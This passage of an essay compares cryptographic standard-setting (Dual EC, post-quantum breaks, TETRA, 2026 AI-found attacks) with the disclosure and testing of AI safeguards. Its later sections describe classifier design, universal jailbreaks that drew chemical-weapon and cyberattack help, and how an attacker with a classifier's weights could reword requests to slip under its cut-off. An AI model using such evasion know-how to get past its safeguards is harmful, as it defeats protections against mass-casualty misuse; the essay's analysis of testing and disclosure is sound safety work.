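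Until then, each document's writers had handled comments as they liked. Under the new rules, NIST would publish the comments and answer every one in public. In a 2015 report to its advisory board, NIST promised to do the same with comments from the NSA. NIST also planned to accept comments all year, which would help anyone who found an attack after the deadline, as Gjøsteen had. It would consider an NSA design for a standard only after public review and analysis.

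To get more expertise of its own, NIST added one cryptographer, one guest researcher and one university appointment by October 2014, then put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work in 2015.

The rule on comments would probably have done the most to stop Dual EC. NIST would have had to answer Ferguson's attack in writing, and a reply that the NSA had chosen the points "in a secure, classified way" would have looked weak in print. The new appeals procedure would have done less, because an appellant can argue only that NIST skipped a procedural step, and a standard can go through every step and still be unsafe.

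Kelsey's slides suggest that expertise mattered more than procedure. The NSA had supplied two of the standard's four generators. NIST's staff, which included no specialist in elliptic curves, extensively modified the one based on hashing but left the other, Dual EC, alone.

Kelsey doubted that the reforms would prevent another Dual EC, writing that they might help, "but mostly they're not enough". He put more hope in a change of culture at NIST, independent expertise and a different relationship with the NSA. He also wanted NIST to recognise that well-funded attackers were targeting standards. He noted that standards bodies were used to companies manoeuvring over patents, but not to participants trying to weaken a standard to exploit it.

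His doubt seems justified. An agency could sign its work, answer every comment and submit to public analysis, and still get a weak design accepted if nobody outside the agency knew the technique needed to find the weakness.

NIST has remained the main source of international standards, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. A reader commenting under *On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA* (Schneier, 2022) points out that people may rely on NIST simply because nobody else can do the job.

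### Refusing a cipher because of its designer

In June 2013, shortly before the Dual EC scandal, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for sensors, radio tags and other devices with little memory or power. The agency then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which had accepted Dual EC in 2005, to make them a standard.

The technical case for Simon and Speck was fairly good. Speck uses three simple operations (addition, bit rotation and XOR), and Simon is about as simple. Neither has lookup tables like those in DES, so there are few places to hide a back door. Both ciphers performed very well on small devices, and academics had published dozens of papers attacking them. The best attacks on the largest version of Speck reached 25 of its 34 rounds, or 74%, close to the 70% that cryptanalysts had reached for Rijndael with a 128-bit key when NIST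 chose it. Nobody had published an attack on the full version of either cipher by the time ISO decided.

Critics also had technical objections. The smallest versions encrypted only 32 bits at a time. With blocks that small, repeats become likely after about 2^16 blocks (262 kilobytes, less than many photographs) and can leak information about the message. The NSA's original paper also left out the designers' own attempts to break the ciphers and their reasons for the number of rounds. The agency published fuller notes in 2017, but Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, said it still hadn't properly answered the experts' questions.

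Reuters reported in September 2017 that delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel were resisting the proposal, and that the NSA had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. Dropping the weaker versions removed the objection about small blocks, but ISO's committee still cancelled the project in April 2018.

The delegates were rejecting the designer at least as much as the design. Rejecting a design because of its designer's bad reputation can go wrong in the same way as accepting one because of a good reputation, since reputation is no substitute for analysis. Someone applying the delegates' rule in 1977 would have rejected the S-boxes in DES, which turned out to be sound.

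Still, I think the refusal was reasonable, mainly because ISO had already standardised other ciphers for small devices, so nobody needed Simon or Speck. If outsiders can't rule out a planted weakness and have a good alternative, they should use it, as NIST could have done with Dual EC. The request for the designers' own analysis was also fair, whoever the designers were, because that analysis would have shown outsiders how hard somebody had tried to break the ciphers.

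Despite the refusal, ISO included both ciphers later in 2018 in its standards for radio tags, which a different committee writes.

### What the post-quantum competition caught

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections. In December 2016 NIST invited designs for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. As with AES, anyone could try to break the designs before people depended on them.

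The two best-known breaks came in 2022. One was of Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that had reached the last three candidates for signatures. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations that look random but have a hidden structure, which the signer uses to solve them. The basic design had been public for 17 years when Ward Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), used this structure to recover the secret key of the smallest version in an average of 53 hours.

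SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was based on an idea from 2011. Each party takes a secret path from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the curve where it ends. Each also publishes where the path sends certain points, which the other needs to compute the shared key. In July 2022, less than four weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round of the competition, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used these extra points to reconstruct the path. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core and relied on a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

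Everything needed for the SIKE attack had therefore been public for 11 years, but finding the attack required someone who knew both the cipher and a fairly remote piece of mathematics. Nearly all the reviewers shared a blind spot like the one in the earlier calculation.

Many submissions besides these two failed. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel Bernstein, one of the Dual EC researchers, counted the failed submissions. He treated a submission as broken if known attacks brought its smallest version below NIST's minimum security level, so many of the breaks were less severe than Rainbow's.

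| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first round | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

The submissions that NIST chose did worse than the unbroken group as a whole, though one would expect them to do better. Cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the submissions that were still in the running, which would make the unselected ones look safer than they are. NIST also cared about speed and size, and a faster design often leaves a smaller safety margin against better attacks. The counts alone can't separate these explanations. Bernstein had co-designed several submissions and was a prominent critic of NIST's choices, but the attacks he counted are public, so others can check his count.

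The 48% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the competition was meant to find failures. NIST had not standardised Rainbow or SIKE when researchers broke them. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real traffic in 2019, but they used a hybrid, which combined it with an established elliptic-curve method so that an attacker would have had to break both.

NIST's first three post-quantum standards date from August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

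Open review has also exposed false alarms. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the foundations of lattice cryptography. Eight days later, two readers independently found an error in it. According to the security company Keyfactor, another argument appeared to threaten lattice schemes, but about two weeks later three researchers proved that it could not lead to an efficient attack.

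### What years without a break support

Rainbow's 17 years and SIKE's 11 raise the question of how much comfort anyone should take from a long record of failed attacks. Suppose that a scheme has the same chance of falling every year, that nobody knows what the chance is, and that every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. After n years without a break, the chance of a break in the next year is

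1/(n + 2)

and the chance of a break at some point in the next ten years is

10/(n + 11)

For SIKE's underlying idea after 11 years, this gives about an 8% chance of a break in the next year and a 45% chance in the next decade. For Rainbow after 17 years, the chances are 5% and 36%. A scheme that had survived for 50 years would still have a 16% chance of being broken in the next decade.

The exact figures don't deserve much weight because the starting assumption is pessimistic, but the pattern is useful. The risk is roughly inversely proportional to the time survived, as in Anderson's model of software testing. A cipher's survival for twenty years is therefore much better evidence that it will last another two years than that it will last another fifty. The longer period matters because some secrets have to last for decades, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later.

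Calendar years are also a crude measure of how much effort attackers made. Outsiders can learn little about a new kind of attacker from even a long record, because earlier attackers lacked its abilities.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme in a later NIST competition. The company's researchers had found the attack with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which took about 60 hours to develop and verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK had been open to attempted attacks since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

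The attack cut the work of breaking a small challenge version of HAWK from about 2^64 steps to 2^38. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, the estimated work fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108. That is still too many to carry out, but it is below NIST's benchmark of about 2^143 for its lowest security level. HAWK's designers, whom Anthropic had told about the attack in June, withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement.

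HAWK's four quiet years were evidence of how well it resisted human cryptanalysts using the methods they knew, but turned out to be much weaker evidence of how well it would resist 60 hours of work by a capable model. Older ciphers have much longer records, but nearly all of that history also predates such models.

### A certified voting system and a secret police cipher

Open competitions catch flaws before people rely on a system. In two other cases, outsiders got to examine systems that official reviewers had already approved.

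Swiss Post wanted to offer online voting to more voters, using software from the Spanish company Scytl. Scytl had supplied mathematical proofs of security, and the auditing firm KPMG had certified the system. Federal rules also required Swiss Post to publish the source code before wider use, which it did in February 2019. Registered reviewers had to accept restrictions on what they could disclose, but Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague worked from a copy already circulating and publicly reported a serious flaw about five weeks after the code came out.

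The system shuffled the encrypted votes to separate them from the voters' names. The server doing the shuffling had to prove that it had not changed any votes, and part of the proof was a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The server commits to a number m by publishing

C = mG + rH

where r is a random number and G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve (Scytl used a different kind of group, but the algebra is the same). The server should not be able to open the envelope later and show a different number. But suppose that it knows a number d for which H = dG. Then C is simply (m + rd)G, and any other pair with the same total will also open it. If d is 3, the server can commit to m = 5 with r = 4, for a total of 17. It can later claim that it committed to m = 2 with r = 5, which also gives 17.

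Scytl's software let the server generate these fixed values without proving that it didn't know the relation between them. A corrupt server could therefore have replaced votes and produced a proof that passed every check. Dual EC had the same flaw in principle. Deriving the values from a public string is the remedy in both cases.

Swiss Post said that Scytl had known of the problem since 2017 and had not fully corrected it. There was no sign that anyone had exploited it. Researchers soon found a second flaw, which also affected the version that several cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that system before the May vote. The certificate and the proofs were of some use, but the proofs held only if the values were trustworthy, and nobody had made sure that the software met that condition.

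The flaw in the police-radio case was much simpler and survived much longer. Police forces, armies and operators of power grids and railways around the world use the TETRA radio standard. The European standards body ETSI published most of the standard in 1995 but kept the encryption algorithms secret, and manufacturers had to sign non-disclosure agreements to get them. Everyone else had to trust ETSI and the manufacturers.

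In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio. One of them, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before using it. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit keys, a number the EFF's 1998 machine could have tried in a twentieth of a second. The researchers could find the right key in under a minute on ordinary hardware.

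ETSI objected to the term "back door" and said that export controls at the time had determined TEA1's strength. That may well explain the design, but buyers who saw an 80-bit key had no way of knowing how short its effective length was. Any competent cryptographer with the full description would have noticed the shortening almost immediately. Unlike the suspected back door in Dual EC, this flaw was protected only by the secrecy of the design, which kept it hidden for 28 years.

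After the disclosure, ETSI decided to publish its algorithms. It also suggested that worried users add a second layer of encryption running from one radio to the other. In 2025 the same researchers examined one version of this layer in a radio made by Sepura. It used AES with a 128-bit key, but one setting reduced the key's effective length to 56 bits, the same as DES. The second layer was not part of ETSI's standard, and products differ, so not everyone who followed the advice was exposed. But buyers would again have had difficulty finding out whether they were, because the design of this layer was also secret.

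### Lattice results that anyone could check

At the end of November 2026, AI companies' discoveries about cryptography led to two very different announcements within three days.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main result was a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had given drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), dates their access to November 16. CIRG had 21 members, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

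Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published Lean versions of its main claims. Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof, so a reader who runs the check doesn't have to trust Anthropic, Claude or the panel about whether the proof is valid.

But Lean does not establish what a theorem means for a cipher in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes this point, and the new algorithm illustrates it well. Leaving out less important factors, CIRG gives its running time as

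n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured piece of the lattice, k is the number of pieces and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. ML-KEM has n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is 256^8, or 2^64, which would be a disaster for a security standard. But poly(k) multiplies the exponent. If it is 16, the cost rises to 2^1024, which no computer could ever carry out.

CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a scale it called "galactic". The algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and raise k for more security. CIRG expected the attack to improve and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum ciphers, preferably in hybrids.

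The panel had some conflict of interest. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes a panel member who works at IBM, which the article describes as the developer of the algorithms behind both standards. Tuchman's and Maher's jobs raised a similar concern about the Skipjack panel. The concern matters less here because other cryptographers can redo the estimate from the published algorithm.

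NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It gave no technical reasons, but readers can consult the papers.

Outsiders could not check everything Anthropic reported. The company said it had tried and failed to extend the attack to widely used systems, and had found no better attacks for ordinary computers. The value of these negative results depends on how hard the company tried. CIRG urged AI companies to disclose what they had attempted, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Readers would need that information to estimate p.

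The two weeks of secrecy also let rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption people rely on. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled form of the main paper's title on November 29, and others had worked it out by the next morning. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". His complaint is fair, though it is easier to make once everyone knows the result was harmless.

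### Discoveries that the agencies did not publish

On December 2 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weakened "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers.

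Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

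An outsider could check very little of this:

| What an outsider might ask | Anthropic's lattice papers | The unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it concern? | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, among others | "Some" systems in use |
| Is the mathematics right? | Anyone can run the Lean check | The NCSC calls it "valid" |
| What would an attack cost? | More than 2^1000 quantum operations, by an estimate others can redo | No figure |
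| Who examined it? | A panel that published its reasoning, then anyone who wished | People whom the agencies have not named |

The NCSC's confirmation may not be an independent check, because Whitehouse did not say whether British cryptographers had worked through the attack themselves or had accepted the American account. Nine technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also endorsed the government's advice. According to thezvi, the discoveries came from those two, so their endorsements can't count as outside checks.

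Experts had little evidence, so they studied the wording of the NSA's guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA told operators to remove them but temporarily accepted some larger versions of older ciphers. Matishak and Martin urged caution because the listed methods already lacked approval for these networks and the NSA had not said in the guidance that anyone had weakened them. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean that the attack is still impractical.

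Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a public October preprint by researchers in Bochum, Germany, with a method of attacking elliptic curves on ordinary computers that is faster for large enough curves. For a curve of b bits, it takes about 2^(c × b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps. The preprint does not give the constant c, so even its readers could not tell whether P-256 was in danger. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, attacking P-256 takes 2^152 steps, more than the 2^128 of the known attack. If c is one half, it takes 2^76, which would be a serious problem.

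Google and Mozilla did not wait for an answer. On December 3 both announced that they would move away from P-256.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticised the secrecy. By his account, the experts who knew the details had promised not to reveal them, which left the public with hints. He feared that organisations would break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer.

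There is still a serious case for withholding the discoveries. NIST could let anyone attack HAWK or Rainbow because no one relied on them. If the discoveries concern P-256, an attacker could use a published method against systems all over the world, and replacing a cipher everywhere takes years. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's chief research officer warned his staff that a breakthrough in encryption could "melt the internet".

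The agencies could have named the affected ciphers and kept the method secret, which would have let organisations fix the right systems first. But it would also have told attackers where to look, and by late 2026 many of them could use capable AI models to search. Searching for an attack is much more worthwhile when you know one exists. This risk seems to me the best argument for the agencies' vagueness, although the argument weakened quickly once experts had guessed the likely target.

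The agencies were also asking for a different kind of trust than NIST had placed in the NSA over Dual EC. In 2026 people had to take the NSA's word that the change was urgent, but not that the replacements were safe. Dual EC was the NSA's own design, with constants that only the NSA could explain. The replacements had come through an open competition, and outsiders had been attacking them since 2017.

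They could limit even that risk with a hybrid system, which adds ML-KEM to its existing elliptic-curve method and stays secure as long as either one is unbroken. If the warning proved exaggerated, the system's owner would have lost some money and a little speed. If P-256 was broken, the connection would depend on ML-KEM alone, and the evidence for that cipher is public.

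## What outsiders can be shown of an AI safeguard

Anyone may study ML-KEM, because knowing its design doesn't help an eavesdropper who lacks the key. Most measures that AI companies use to prevent misuse of their models have no key. If a company published every detail of the filter that stops its model from helping with chemical weapons, people seeking that help could use the details to get past the filter. But outsiders would have to take the company's word that the filter works if it published nothing.

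### How a safeguard differs from a cipher

A mitigation is a measure meant to lower a risk from an AI system. Some mitigations change the model itself. Developers can train it to turn down dangerous requests (refusal training) or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning). Others work from outside the model, such as classifiers, programs that check messages and block harmful ones. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes Britain's NCSC on both kinds. Developers can also limit who may use a model and close accounts that misuse it.

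An input that gets past these defences is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds one kind of filter. The company starts with a list of principles about what to allow, which permit a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Its model Claude then generates many sample conversations, both allowed and forbidden, including some in the style of known jailbreaks, and the company trains classifiers on them.

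*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. A small component called a probe monitors the numbers the model computes internally as it writes an answer. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system combines the probe's and the classifier's scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

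People chose the principles and the cut-off, but training produced the rule that separates blocked answers from allowed ones. That rule is in the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the classifier's designers can't read it directly from them.

| | A cipher such as AES | A safeguard such as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People specified every step | People chose the training method and the cut-off, and training produced the rest |
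| Changes | Same design since 2001 | Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems for one paper |
| Secret | A key that users can replace | No key, though the developer may hide weights, cut-offs and training data |
| What counts as a break | A method faster than trying every key | An answer that a grader considers detailed enough to be harmful |
| Usual price of more protection | More computing | More computing, or more harmless requests blocked |

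AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then is evidence about the cipher people use today. A failed attack on last year's classifier is weaker evidence about this year's, which may have different flaws.

Like a cipher key, a classifier's weights can be kept secret and replaced. But a retrained classifier may repeat its predecessor's mistakes, whereas knowledge of an old AES key doesn't help an attacker against a new one. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different components scored a set of jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did, which suggests that changing the kind of filter improves protection more than training another of the same kind.

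### The argument for openness, and what it leaves out

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues that much of what security researchers learned about openness carries over to AI. For example, publishing a flaw, usually after giving the developer time to fix it, helps other designers avoid it.

The paper's most practical suggestion is that AI developers publish threat models, which describe the attacks a system should withstand and those it is not designed to stop. It finds that AI researchers have worked more on the first kind of attack than on the second. For example, a developer might state that its filter should stop a novice working alone for a week but not a team of experts. Outsiders could test that claim, and the statement would tell attackers very little.

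The paper also describes what happened with anonymised data. Organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, although some experts had warned that people could be identified from them. Organisations took the risk more seriously after researchers had identified people. AI companies may likewise need to see successful attacks before they accept that a safeguard is weak.

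None of this requires a company to release every detail. The paper acknowledges a difficulty that it says has no good counterpart in security. AI systems often depend on a numerical measure of what their designers want, and people who know the measure can aim for a good score without doing what the designers wanted. For example, an attacker who knows how a filter scores requests can reword one until it scores just below the cut-off while keeping the dangerous content.

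Releasing the classifier itself would be even riskier. Someone attacking a company's service has to send every attempt to the company, which can notice repeated blocked requests and close the account. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker could try millions of variations in private and use the weights to work out which changes lower the score. Cipher designers assume attackers have this advantage and build ciphers to withstand it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, so a developer that published its classifier would give up some real protection.

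This is a reason not to publish a safeguard's details, but a much weaker reason not to show them to a few carefully chosen testers. If a company shows its filter to skilled outsiders while attackers can only send queries, the secrecy slows only the attackers, which avoids the tie in Anderson's model of software testing. The drawback is that the public again has to trust people who saw details it could not see.

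### Queries, internals and documents

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can give outside evaluators: access to the model, information about it and time.

With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers. The company may also let them switch off the classifiers or use a version without refusal training, which helps them tell whether the model can't answer a dangerous question or its safeguards are stopping it. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the classifiers' responses. Evaluators may also be able to train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers everything, including the classifiers, so evaluators can test each part separately. As of January 2026, Charnock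 and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed commercial model with white-box access.

Deeper access should raise p, the chance that a reviewer finds an existing flaw. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had unusually deep access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI could see the written reasoning of the system that monitored the model and could use versions of the model without the usual refusals. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes. Nobody ran the same test with queries alone, so it's unclear how many of the vulnerabilities AISI would have found that way.

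Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with five weeks for the Skipjack panel.

Charnock and colleagues also grade how much a company might tell evaluators about its mitigations. Here are their three levels, with what an attacker might gain from a leak:

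| Level | What the company discloses | What evaluators can do with it | What a leak could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of mitigations, known vulnerabilities and types of incident tracked | See which defences are supposed to exist | A general idea of what to expect |
| Substantial | How the filters and refusal rules fit together, error rates and cut-offs | Look for gaps and judge whether monitoring is adequate | Likely weak points |
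| Comprehensive | The classifiers and their weights, safety training data, sets of attack prompts and staff access rules | Test each defence directly | Ready-made attacks, and a filter to practise on in private |

The paper lists filter cut-offs under both "substantial" and "comprehensive". This may be a slip, but cut-offs are hard to classify. A cut-off of 0.7 means little to someone who can't see the scores, but someone who has the classifier can use it to work out exactly which attacks will get through. The risk in disclosing one detail therefore depends on what else the company has disclosed or might leak.

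Charnock and colleagues think that a bare list is not enough even for their lowest overall access level, because the European code expects evaluators to judge how well mitigations work. They would add the filters' architecture and performance figures. Anthropic has already made some of this public. Cunningham and colleagues published the two-stage design, the share of ordinary requests it blocks (0.05%) and the formula for combining the two scores. Readers can understand how the system works, but they would need the classifiers to check the results.

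### Testing a model without taking a copy

A company can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model on its own servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any test on a model's internals but not copy its weights.

Sometimes the evaluator has secrets too. A government may not want to show a company its list of questions about biological weapons, and a company that saw the list could train its model to pass. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial by AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that dealt with both problems. They used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read:

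1. Anthropic supplied a model, and AISI supplied biology questions and the code for running the test.
2. Both sides approved the code. Anthropic could read it but could not see the questions.
3. The enclave ran the test in under two hours and produced certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.

This was a trial run on GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, using public questions, so nothing secret was at risk. Beers and Toner think researchers have solved the basic scientific problems, but they expect the largest models to require significant engineering work.

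Anthropic could still refuse a test under this arrangement. A certificate that the right code ran also does not prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Beers and Toner mention future checks against a company swapping in a different model. Until such checks exist, an evaluator has to trust the company not to do this.

### What 3,000 failed attempts can show

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If the chance of success were higher, such a run would be even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n failures and no successes the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

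An attack success rate of 0.1% is not especially safe if attackers can automate their work, because someone who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The larger problem is that real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent.

If getting past a safeguard takes four choices, each with 100 options of which only one works, a random attempt succeeds once in 100 million, and 3,000 random attempts would almost certainly all fail. But if the system's responses reveal when each choice is right, an attacker can work out the choices one at a time, with at most 100 tries for each, and get through in 400 tries or fewer. The testers' limit of 0.1% is correct for random attempts but doesn't apply to this attacker. Once the attacker has the right combination, it works every time until the developer changes the safeguard.

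The nonprofit FAR.AI found that attacks guided by experts worked far more often on real models than random ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that it tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of published techniques and 500 expert-guided attacks. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the guided attacks produced 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random attacks produced 18 and the guided attacks produced 231.

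Neither method produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, 1,500 failures put the success rate of attacks like these below 0.2%. FAR.AI called its test a floor, meaning that a model that passes could still be broken by less familiar methods. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

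### A week of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic first tested its classifiers in a private bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But that prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company built a more usable version and invited the public to attack it from February 3 to 10, 2025. This version was a demonstration and not yet part of Anthropic's products.

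Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

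There were no successes against the safeguard in the first five days. The rule of three, applied to days instead of attempts, would have put the rate of success below about 0.6 a day, or an average of at most about 1.2 successes over the last two days, but there were four. Participants had had time to learn, and they may have been trying harder because Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day. A real attacker could likewise learn from earlier failures or have a stronger motive than the testers.

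Anthropic pointed out that the challenge made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The point about the grader is fair for chemical weapons but probably weaker for cyberattacks, where an attacker can run the code and see whether it works.

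Cunningham and colleagues later reported further tests, which put eight questions to each system. An attack counted as a "high-risk" flaw if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to draw answers that detailed to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
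| One classifier that checks questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier, designed for production use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The zero for the third system is misleading. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding one, so more attempts by the same people might not have helped much.

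The last system looks the strongest, and an improvement is plausible, but these counts alone don't establish one. Testers found one flaw in it after an estimated 1,736 hours. If the newest system were no more secure per attempt than the oldest, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment rules during the series, so the tests were not strictly comparable.

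Similarly, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI had found that safeguards were improving, but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Anyone who finds a jailbreak uninvited may already have broken the company's rules, since usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers. Software companies often offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue them for testing in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. Beers and Toner want the law to protect researchers from account suspensions and legal reprisals.

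In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

OpenAI's public programme for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) explains, and the company handles some kinds of jailbreak in private campaigns. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. For conventional security flaws, the company pays up to nearly $172,000 in exceptional cases, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026).

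Anthropic also has a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants may not disclose what they find without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone may report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

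The same article says that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for such problems because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

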